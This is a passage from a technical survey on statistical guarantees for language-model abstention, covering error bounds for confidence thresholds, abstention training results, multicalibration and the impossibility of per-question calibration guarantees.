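In the invented example, the threshold of 0.8 gives 20 errors in 400 answers. The observed error rate is 5%, but the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 7.2%. At 0.9, with 4 errors in 200 answers, the observed rate is 2% and the bound is about 4.5%. Someone who wants a guaranteed limit of 5% must therefore use 0.9, which gives 20% coverage instead of the 40% that the observed rate would allow.

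### Allowing for many thresholds

This guarantee holds only if the user chose the 0.9 threshold before looking at the results. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest one that passes makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. Tests of different thresholds on the same sample share some of the same answers, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

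One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound equally among the thresholds. With the five thresholds in the example, each gets 1%. The bound at 0.9 then rises to about 5.7%, and no threshold meets the 5% error limit any more. The required sample size grows slowly with the number of thresholds, though. With 101 thresholds, an error-free sample needs 149 accepted answers to meet the limit, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

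The other remedy is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, 0.9 passes and 0.8 fails, so the user keeps 0.9. But the search can stop too early if the strictest threshold accepts very few answers. If it accepts only one answer and that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is still 95%, so the first test fails.

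In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both remedies with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The model got about 55% wrong when it had to answer every question. The researchers used a fifth of the questions to choose among 101 thresholds on the model's stated confidence, and tested the chosen threshold on the rest. With the Bonferroni correction and the simplest of their three prompts, an error limit of 30% let the model answer 43% of the test questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. With a limit of 20%, it answered 20% of the questions and got 13% of them wrong. No threshold passed with a limit of 10%.

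Zong and colleagues started the ordered tests from ten preset points along the scale and divided the 5% among them. At the 20% limit, this raised coverage from 19.7% to 23.2%. With another prompt, the ordered tests yielded no acceptable threshold at that limit, whereas the Bonferroni correction had allowed 16% coverage.

### A guarantee for any score

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn these ideas into a general method for language models. It works as follows:

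1. Run the model on a set of labelled questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and give each an uncertainty score.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the error rate with the Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding formula.
4. Keep the threshold that accepts the most answers while its bound stays within the chosen limit α. If there is none, report that the limit is unattainable.

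In the experiments the score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. The method uses it only to rank answers.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled questions, the method either returns no threshold or returns one whose selective risk is at most α. This limits only the average error rate across accepted answers, so a particular accepted answer may be much less reliable than the average. The theorem also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and new questions are drawn alike, so the guarantee can fail if the questions change. The proof relies on the somewhat stronger assumption that the questions are drawn independently from one population.

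The theorem's guarantee also does not cover the published algorithm as written. The theorem applies to a list of K thresholds fixed beforehand, each tested at δ/K, but the algorithm tries every score in the sample as a threshold, each at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this as ordered testing, but that requires stopping at the first failure, and the algorithm continues.

They tested seven open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. For each, they randomly split the questions in half 100 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. The table gives averages for four of the models on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

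| Model | Error rate with no selection | Selective risk, 5% limit | Coverage, 5% limit | Selective risk, 10% limit | Coverage, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

Average risk was below the limit in nearly every case, but the guarantee is about how often a single calibration exceeds the limit, which Dong and Shinnou don't report. For Qwen2.5-7B at the 5% limit, the standard deviation across splits was 0.6 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one split in eight would have exceeded 5%. Some of that would be chance variation in the test half, so it doesn't prove a violation, but the averages alone can't confirm the guarantee either.

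Vicuna-13B's 5.5% comes from only 14 splits, because no threshold passed in the other 86. On TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B had a threshold in only one of 100 splits, with a risk of 5.7%. Neither figure necessarily contradicts the theorem, because finding no threshold counts as a success under it. But when most samples can't support a risk limit, the few that seem to are likely to do so by chance. If a method usually finds no threshold, users therefore have less reason to trust one it does find than 1 − δ suggests.

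The choice of bound mattered most at the strictest limit. On TriviaQA at the 5% limit, the Hoeffding bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The Clopper-Pearson bound yielded one in every split for four models and in at least some splits for the other three. A TriviaQA answer counted as right if its sentence-similarity score with the reference answer was at least 0.6, and the guarantee applies only to errors defined that way.

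### Training models to abstain

Developers can apply a confidence threshold outside the model, or they can train the model itself to say "I don't know". This training usually rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives refusals a score in between. Zhang and colleagues asked whether it makes models better at choosing which questions to refuse.

At a fixed coverage, a trained model can have a lower risk for two reasons. It may get more questions right, or it may refuse more of the questions it would have got wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate the two exactly. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate and c the coverage. Let G_ans be the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered, and let G_dis be the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong. Then

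selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

In the invented example at 80% coverage, a threshold refuses 200 questions, 150 of which the model got wrong, so G_dis is 75%. The threshold doesn't change any answers, so G_ans is zero and the risk is 0.375 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75%. If a trained model refuses only as well as the threshold but also corrects a net 40 of the answers it gives, G_ans is 40/800, or 5%, and the risk falls to 13.75%.

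Zhang and colleagues compared confidence thresholds with TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.29% of the questions that the TruthRL models refused were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.47% for a threshold on token probability and 84.64% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage was better answering, with an average G_ans of 5.07%.

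They then trained models for accuracy alone and added a threshold afterwards. When the threshold was applied to scores from a small classifier on the model's internal activations, average selective risk was 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL at the same coverage and 31.3% for the original model with a semantic-entropy threshold. This combination had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for refusing. Its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where its risk was 5.05 points lower; on the other two models it was 0.30 points higher. These results are stronger evidence that a separate threshold can match abstention training than that it can outperform it.

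Training for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often made the confidence signals of Llama-3.1-8B worse at ranking answers. The classifier was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

Abstention training also gives little control over coverage. Across the three TruthRL rewards, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward for refusing didn't always make a model answer more. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests why changing the reward may have either almost no effect or an extreme one. In its experiment, a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics problems and received one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for an error. At the start it got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering everything earned a higher average reward than refusing everything as long as λ was below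 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

Below that penalty the model kept answering. At 1.25 times the switch point it answered 94% of problems, because training raised its accuracy past the 75% needed before it learned to refuse most problems. At four times the switch point it needed 90% accuracy but reached no more than 80%, and it stopped answering during training. The penalty pushed the model towards answering nearly everything or nothing, when the best policy would have been to answer only the problems it was most likely to get right.

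### Do models refuse more when errors cost more?

A user could avoid both training and thresholds if telling a model how errors are penalized were enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests scored on accuracy alone reward guessing. They propose stating a threshold t in the prompt, with one point for a right answer, zero for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so that a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. According to Moon, the four frontier models in their case study abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

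The models that Wang and colleagues tested answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Their average stated confidence also stayed steady across penalties, so the models still had a confidence signal but failed to use it when deciding whether to answer.

Zong and colleagues varied the reward for refusing too. They asked the model for its best guess after each refusal to see which refusals were justified. The table shows how GPT-5 mini behaved on PopQA under four payoff schemes, and the rule that would earn the most points under each.

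| Right | Wrong | Refusal | Best rule | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | answer above 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | answer above 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | answer above 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no visible effect, although it should have made the model refuse nearly everything. Multiplying the reward for refusing by 100 had a large effect, but the model still gave about two thirds of its right answers, even though each one scored 39 points less than refusing.

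*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain, and modelled each refusal as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. It argues that confidence drives behaviour. That would help explain which questions a model refuses, but a model can refuse its least confident answers first and still refuse too many or too few, given the consequences of wrong answers and refusals.

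Moon tested that stopping point in the most detail, on 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average refusals from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased refusals, but it reduced them by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. One model version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as refusing at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

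Refusals were already at 93% at the 50% threshold, which left little room for them to rise. But four other models refused only 38% to 66% of questions under the same instruction, and their refusals rose by at most 3.4 points. Even when Moon told the 12 versions the probability that their answer was right, their choices barely followed the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this task, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold barely changed how often they refused.

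Applying the threshold outside the 12 versions, to recalibrated scores, made coverage fall as the threshold rose, as it should. The versions answered 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method clearly earned more points than asking for "I abstain", mainly because the models answered more questions. At 75%, there was no clear difference in points.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds, using 50% and 90% as examples. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both trained versions answer about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

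## Selecting by kind of question, and why no guarantee reaches the single question

When a confidence threshold can't distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones, as with kinds A and B, one can instead check the model's confidence separately on each kind of question. This works if someone has listed the kinds beforehand and has enough checked answers for each. Dividing questions into narrower kinds requires more checked answers in total, and no method can guarantee anything useful about a single question without assumptions about the data.

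### Calibration on every listed group

A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group in a list fixed beforehand. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They worried about a lender whose algorithm predicts the same low chance of repaying a mortgage for everyone in a poor community. That prediction can be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for the members who would repay, even if the lender's own records could have identified them.

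For a language model, the groups are kinds of question. Take all the questions in one group to which the model gives confidence v. Multicalibration requires, for every group on the list and every v,

|share of these answers that are right − v| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance such as 0.05. The definition exempts a share ε of each group, because some confidence levels occur too rarely to check. The groups can overlap. A question may be about medicine, in Spanish and about a recent event, and the confidence then has to be calibrated on all three groups.

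If a model's confidences are multicalibrated, a selector that accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence keeps its error rate to about 10% or less in every listed group, apart from the exempted questions. Ordinary calibration ensures this only for all the questions together.

The algorithm that produces such confidences is simple:

1. Start with any confidences. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with 50% for everything, but the model's own confidences would also do.
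2. Go through the groups, and within each group through the confidence levels, skipping combinations with too few questions.
3. For each combination, compare the average confidence with the share of checked answers that are right. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift every confidence in that combination by the difference.
4. Repeat until a full pass finds nothing to correct.

Because groups overlap, correcting one can upset another. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on all of 1,000 questions, 250 of each of four types, with these shares of right answers:

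| | Older topics | Recent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 90% | 70% |
| Law | 80% | 40% |

The listed groups are medicine, law and recent topics. The algorithm makes five corrections:

| Correction | Group and confidence | Share right, and new confidence | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at 80% | 60% | 0.0200 |
| 2 | Recent topics at 80% | 70% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Recent topics at 60% | 40% | 0.0100 |
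| 4 | Medicine at 80% | 90% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Law at 60% | 80% | 0.0100 |

Medicine passes its first check because the 90% and the 70% average out to 80%. The error appears only after the second correction moves the recent medical questions to 70%. The first correction lowers the confidence on older legal questions from 80%, which was right, to 60%, but it improves the confidence on recent legal questions by more than it worsens the confidence on older ones.

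The last column shows why the process has to stop. The squared error here is the squared gap between the confidence and the true chance of being right, averaged over all questions. It starts at 0.045, and the five corrections bring it to zero. Correcting a combination lowers the squared error by the combination's share of all questions times the square of its average gap. Let s be the share in the smallest combination the algorithm checks. If each correction removes an average gap of at least ε, it lowers the squared error by at least sε². The squared error can't start above 1 or fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(sε²) corrections. Corrections are less exact when the gaps are estimated from a sample, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that each still lowers the squared error by at least a sixteenth of sε².

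Multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions less accurate, because every correction brings the confidences closer to the truth on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any predictor multicalibrated with at most a slight increase in squared error.

### What a longer list costs

The limit on the number of corrections doesn't depend on how many groups are on the list. But the algorithm has to search the list for each correction, so its running time grows in proportion to the list's length. The number of checked answers grows much more slowly. The bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove is proportional to

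log(number of groups) ÷ (ε^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the share of questions in the smallest group. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45, and halving the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. A long list is therefore affordable, but a strict tolerance is expensive.

The search is faster for some lists, such as those where a few simple features define all the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that no shortcut works for every list, because finding a miscalibrated group is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe is intractable in the worst case.

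Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that the number of checked cases also grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. This matters for someone who wants a calibrated probability for each of 20 diagnoses, but less for a selector, because an answer can only be right or wrong.

Multiaccuracy is a less demanding standard that requires only that the average confidence in each group match the group's accuracy. A model can meet it and still be seriously overconfident on some questions. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence on half the questions in a group and 0% on the other half, and half its answers are right at each level. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 50%, so it passes, even though half the answers it gave 100% confidence are wrong.

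Gopalan and colleagues propose a series of standards between the two. The first step up from multiaccuracy also requires the average of confidence × (outcome − confidence) to be near zero in each group, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example this average is −0.25, so the model fails. They prove that confidences that pass can't vary more within a group than the true chances do, which rules out this kind of overconfidence.

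### Groups for free-form questions

Lenders have records with fixed fields, such as age and income, from which to define groups. Questions to a language model come as free text. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *β-calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores for Generative QA*, therefore form the groups automatically. In their notation β is a rule that puts each question and its answer into exactly one group. A model's confidence is β-calibrated if, for every confidence level p and every group s,

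P(answer is right | confidence = p, group = s) = p.

One example is a model whose calibration errors cancel across two users. It reports 80% confidence in every answer, but it is right 65% of the time for one user and 95% for the other.

To form the groups, a small language model called DistilBERT turns each question and answer into 768 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A tree then repeatedly splits the texts, using one number at each split. Within each group, the method sorts the checked answers by confidence into bins of roughly equal size. A new answer's corrected confidence is the share of checked answers in its bin that were right.

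With N checked answers in total and at least b in each bin, the gap between corrected confidence and accuracy is at most

√(ln(2N/(bδ)) ÷ (2(b − 1)))

in every bin of every group at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep the gap within 10 points, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 answers per bin when N is 1,000 and about 500 when N is 20,000. So 1,000 checked answers are enough for only three bins altogether, and 20,000 for 40, which might be ten groups with four confidence levels each.

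A second version of the method helps with small groups. It first fits a curve relating confidence to accuracy in each group, using the overall pattern to inform the curves for small groups, and then bins the fitted values. The error in the fitted curve adds to the bound.

Manggala and colleagues tested both versions on five question sets with two open models, Mistral and Gemma. They report that calibration within groups improved by about 10 to 40%, and selective answering by up to 30%. Their measure of selective answering depends on the confidence values as well as their order, so it can improve even if the ranking doesn't. Llama 3.1 labelled the answers as right or wrong. The guarantee therefore applies to those labels, and to actual correctness only if someone also measures how often the labels are wrong.

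The groups in β-calibration don't overlap, which makes it easier to achieve than multicalibration but also weaker. A model could be calibrated in every cluster of similar texts and still be overconfident about recent events, if questions about them make up a small part of many clusters.

### Finding a good subset by searching the results

Both methods use groups that someone defined without looking at which answers were right. A user may be tempted instead to check the answers first and then keep the groups where the model did well.

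Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right on every kind of question, and someone checks 100 groups of 10 questions each. The chance that a group has no errors is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so about 11 groups will have none. Together they contain about 110 answers, all correct. The calculation for a threshold fixed in advance would put the error rate for these groups below 3%. But the model will still get 20% of new questions from the same groups wrong.

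Searching for calibrated groups is just as misleading. If the model gives 95% confidence throughout, it is 15 points overconfident on every kind of question. Yet about 38 of the 100 groups will have nine or ten right answers out of ten, so they will appear well calibrated. Larger groups reduce the problem, but even with 50 questions in each, about five of the 100 will be at least 90% accurate.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the point of view of an auditor who looks at the outcomes and finds a group that did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed a real difference, or the group may have been lucky. They imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were calibrated in both. But the mayor of the first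 city can still complain that the forecast was 80% on both of its sunny days. Nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand, which is why multicalibration covers only groups identifiable from the data available when the prediction is made.

This condition alone doesn't solve the problem of the 11 lucky groups, because anyone could identify them by subject before asking the model a question. The mistake was to choose them by their results and then use the same results as evidence.

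One remedy is to fix the list of groups beforehand and apply the Bonferroni correction, as with a list of thresholds. Supporting a 5% error limit in each of 100 groups then requires 149 error-free answers per group, or about 15,000 in all.

The other remedy is to search freely on one set of questions and then test the chosen subset on fresh ones. In the example, 110 new questions from the lucky groups would produce about 22 errors and expose the mistake. A fresh test of the whole subset needs only 59 error-free answers for the same 5% limit, but it doesn't support a claim about each group in the subset. If the subset fails, testing another one on the same questions makes those questions part of the search. Manggala and colleagues kept the steps separate by using 20% of each question set to build the groups, 60% to correct the confidences, 10% to choose settings and 10% for the final test.

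The multicalibration algorithm can't avoid reusing its data so easily. Each correction changes which questions share a confidence level, so earlier results determine what the algorithm checks next. Using new questions for every correction would take a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the algorithm can learn from the sample. It submits its current average confidence for a combination and receives only a confirmation if that is close enough, or a slightly inaccurate estimate of the correct value if it isn't. They borrow this technique from differential privacy, which limits how much any result can depend on a single record. That limit also stops the algorithm from fitting its corrections to chance patterns in the sample.

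### Why a guarantee for each question is impossible

Narrower groups seem to lead towards a reliable figure for the single question someone is asking. Most of the theory on whether this is possible concerns prediction intervals, which are ranges of values with a guarantee about how often they contain the true value. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of questions that a selector accepts, which is also called coverage.

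Split conformal prediction guarantees that its intervals will contain the true value at a chosen rate, on average. For example, suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and we know the sizes of its errors on 99 patients. Each new patient gets an interval that extends above and below the prediction by the 95th smallest of those errors. If the new patient and the 99 are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the patient's true result, however bad the model is.

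Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that intervals with a 95% guarantee on average could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to make up for it. A patient would rather have a 95% guarantee for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that this is impossible in any useful form. If a method guarantees the hit rate for almost every single input, in every possible population, then its intervals have infinite average length at almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice. The idea of the proof is as follows:

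1. Suppose a method guarantees a 95% hit rate on every single input, whatever the population.
2. Choose one input and a tiny region around it that contains a millionth of the population. A sample of 10,000 checked cases has a 99% chance of containing nothing from that region.
3. Imagine a second population that is identical except inside the region, where the true values are completely different.
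4. Samples from the two populations will almost always look the same, so the method will give the same interval for the chosen input in both.
5. The guarantee also applies to the second population, so the interval must contain the completely different value about 95% of the time.
6. That value could have been anything. The interval must therefore contain any value we name about 95% of the time, which makes it useless.

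*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the result by treating each value outside the interval as rejected by a statistical test. A test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time in every population has at most a 5% chance of detecting the altered population, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

Strictly, the condition that inputs never recur doesn't hold for questions in text, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. If users often ask exactly the same question, someone can count how often the model gets it right. But the argument applies with little change to any question too rare to appear in the checked sample, which includes most questions of any length.

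A selector needs the chance that an answer is right, rather than an interval for a numerical value, but the same obstacle arises. Suppose that in one population every answer has a 60% chance of being right. In another, made up of a billion questions, the model always gets the same 60% right and the rest wrong, with no pattern to which are which. You can't tell these populations apart from a sample of 1,000 answers unless a question comes up more than once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar construction, and its bound on the chance of noticing a difference is about 0.05% for these numbers.

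In the second population, each question's true chance is either 0 or 1. A range guaranteed to contain the true chance in every population must therefore usually include 0 or 1, even in the first population, where the true chance is 60%. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows that however many answers someone checks, there are populations where ranges with a 95% guarantee average at least 45 percentage points wide.

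The second population is also closer to how language models work. If a model's settings make its output repeatable and the question has a definite answer, the model gets it right every time or wrong every time. A figure of 60% then describes a group of similar questions and has no meaning for a single question.

### Which calibration methods can carry a guarantee

Gupta and colleagues use this result to determine which calibration methods can have a guarantee for every population. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores) and beta calibration (which fits a more flexible curve and is unrelated to β-calibration) can't. All three turn different scores into different confidences. When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, hardly any two answers get the same confidence, so nobody can count how often answers with a particular confidence are right. Gupta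 and colleagues prove that, for any such method, there are models and populations on which the calibration error doesn't shrink to zero, even with unlimited checked answers.

Binning avoids the problem by giving many answers the same confidence. With 10 bins of 500 checked answers each and an accuracy of 80%, their formula bounds the gap at about 10 points in all the bins at once, with 95% probability. But a selector can no longer rank the answers within a bin.

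Temperature scaling can still work well, despite the theorem, when a single temperature happens to suit the model and the questions. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption about them that someone has to check.

### Between the average and the single question

Barber and colleagues looked for a compromise, such as a 95% hit rate in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without needing a list of the groups. A method with a 99.5% hit rate overall achieves this trivially. It fails on only 0.5% of cases, so even if all the failures fell in one group of 10%, that group's failure rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the compromise with intervals that are substantially shorter on average. Protecting every large group therefore requires intervals about as long as those needed to reduce the overall failure rate tenfold.

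The same arithmetic applies to a selector. If the selective risk is at most 0.5%, any tenth of the accepted answers has an error rate of at most 5%, however someone picks that tenth.

A better guarantee is possible if the list of groups is restricted enough. Statisticians measure the list's flexibility by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Barber and colleagues show that if the VC dimension is at least about twice the sample size, a guarantee for every group on the list is as hard to provide as one for all large groups. If it is far below the sample size, efficient intervals are possible.

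Suppose, for example, that we want a guarantee for every neighbourhood of similar questions, with similarity measured by the 768 numbers that Manggala and colleagues use. Spherical neighbourhoods in 768 dimensions have a VC dimension of 769, so the impossibility result applies to samples of up to 383 checked answers. The positive result requires the VC dimension to be below a constant times s × n/log²(n), where n is the sample size and s is the share of the smallest protected group. With s at 10% and a million checked answers, s × n/log²(n) is only about 520, which is less than 769. Unless the constant is large enough to make up the difference, the theory guarantees efficient intervals only for samples larger than almost anyone has. Simpler descriptions of the questions would require far fewer checked answers.

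Another approach is to accept that some inputs will have a poor hit rate and limit how many do. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) does this without assumptions about the population beyond those of conformal prediction. If the average failure rate is at most α, then for any share d, at least 1 − d of the inputs have a failure rate of at most α/d. If more than a share d of the inputs had a higher failure rate, their failures alone would push the average above α. For an average hit rate of 95%, at least half the inputs have a hit rate of 90% or more, at least 80% have a hit rate of 75% or more, and at least 90% have a hit rate of 50% or more.

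This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the bound stops ruling anything out when d falls to α. For a selector with a selective risk of 5%, the bound means that at most a quarter of the accepted questions can have an error chance above 20%, but a user can't tell whether a given question is one of them.

Colombo also derives a tighter bound for methods whose hit rate varies little from input to input. If the hit rate has a variance of 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have a hit rate of 65% or more, rather than the 50% or more of the general case. In tests on four data sets, including images and crime statistics, the estimated variances were between 0.007 and 0.015.

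These estimates are weak evidence, however. Each one averages the results of an input's nearest neighbours, and the number of neighbours was the logarithm of the sample size, which gives 5 for 200 examples. If each result has a 95% chance of success, the average of five has a variance of 0.0095 from chance alone. Averaging over neighbours that aren't alike can also hide true variation. Colombo acknowledges that nobody can bound the error of such an estimate in a finite sample without further assumptions.

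A guarantee for the particular sample someone has checked is much easier to get than one for a particular question. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that split conformal methods provide the sample guarantee. With 1,000 checked cases and a target of 95%, there is about a 96% chance that the intervals will contain the true value at least 91% of the time. Like the bounds for confidence thresholds, this protects a user against an unlucky sample but covers only the average hit rate across questions.

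### Choosing the comparison group

Since any guarantee must be about a group, someone must decide which group a question belongs to. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. In the example with medicine and law, the model is right on 70% of all questions, 60% of legal questions, 55% of questions on recent topics, and 40% of legal questions on recent topics. All four figures are accurate and apply to a question about a recent court ruling.

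The narrowest group is a good choice here because it has 250 checked answers. But the question also concerns a particular country, is short, and calls for a date, so someone could narrow the group further. Each added property makes the group more like the question but leaves fewer checked answers to judge the group by. If someone continues until the group contains only that question, the impossibility results apply.

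When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each case the widest interval that any of its groups requires. A selector could similarly assume the lowest success rate among a question's groups. This is safe but can underestimate how often the model is right. If the groups are medicine, law and recent topics, the selector would assume a success rate of 55% for a medical question on a recent topic, although the model is right on 70% of such questions.

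Multicalibration requires a single confidence to fit all the listed groups at once, but many different sets of confidences can pass the same checks. Suppose the list contains only medicine and law. A model that gives 80% on every medical question and 60% on every legal one is perfectly multicalibrated, and so is a model that gives 90%, 70%, 80% and 40% on the four types. On the recent court ruling, the first model gives 60% and the second gives 40%.

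Once recent topics are added to the list, the first model fails, because only 40% of the answers it gives on them with 60% confidence are right. The second model would also fail if the list included countries and the model did much better on some countries' laws than on others. Checked answers can show that a listed property makes a difference, but they can't rule out that an unlisted one does too, so whoever draws up the list has to judge which differences between questions matter for this model.

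## Why choosing the subset requires confidence about confidence

Trusting a model only where it is calibrated may sound like a way to avoid judging its confidence. But someone still has to decide which questions those are before anyone has checked the answers, and that decision is itself a judgement about the model's confidence. The argument has four steps:

1. To trust a model's confidence only where it is calibrated, a user needs a selector that picks out those questions.
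2. The selector can't see whether an answer is right, so it has to predict whether the model's confidence is accurate on questions of that sort.
3. Some of these predictions are wrong, and the trusted subset then includes answers whose confidence is inaccurate.
4. To know how far to trust the subset, the user has to ask where the selector's predictions are accurate. This is the original question again, with the selector in place of the model.

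A second selector could judge the first, but the same question would arise about the second. At first, the consequences of the first selector's mistakes matter more to a user than whether this series has to go on forever.

### What the selector's mistakes cost

The model that gives 95% confidence on all 1,000 questions is right on 285 of the 300 questions of kind A and 280 of the 700 of kind B. A selector that could always tell the two kinds apart would accept every answer of kind A and none of kind B. One that classifies 90% of each kind correctly would accept 270 answers of kind A and 70 of kind B. If its mistakes are unrelated to which answers are right, on average 284.5 of these 340 answers would be right, or 83.7%, though the model gives 95% confidence on every one.

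The gap is large because B is more than twice as common as A, so even a small share of B adds many bad answers. The table keeps the 270 answers of kind A and varies how much of B gets through.

| Share of B accepted | Answers of kind B accepted | All answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 270 | 95% |
| 3.9% | 27 | 297 | 90% |
| 10% | 70 | 340 | 83.7% |
| 20% | 140 | 410 | 76.2% |
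| 30% | 210 | 480 | 70.9% |

The selector can therefore accept at most about 4% of B if 90% of the accepted answers are to be right. The share of accepted answers that are right also depends on the mix of questions. If only 100 of the 1,000 questions were of kind A, the selector that classifies 90% of each kind correctly would accept 90 answers of each kind, and only 67.5% of those 180 answers would be right.

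*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a selector falls short of an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. The model gets 565 answers right, so the ideal selector could accept 340 answers without an error. The 90% selector's accuracy is 16.3 points lower. Someone who knew only the kind of each question would accept all 300 answers of kind A and 40 of kind B, and 88.5% of those would be right. So 11.5 points of the shortfall come from not knowing which answers within a kind are wrong, and the other 4.9, after rounding, come from confusing the kinds.

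Rabanser and Papernot call that last part ranking error. They also allow for chance variation in the sample used to assess the selector, and for changes in the questions afterward. Both affect what the user knows about the selector, which is the problem in step 4.

### Selecting is no easier than finding calibration errors

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that predicting where a model's confidence will fail is closely equivalent to finding out what is wrong with its calibration.

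They start from the error that a model's confidence implies. If a model gives confidence p and is calibrated, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 95%. In the example, this matches the average squared error on A, but the average on B is 0.5425. A loss predictor is a separate model that estimates the error on each question, and it can use the question as well as the confidence. A loss predictor that could distinguish A from B would predict 0.0475 for A and 0.5425 for B, which is more accurate than the estimate implied by the model's confidence.

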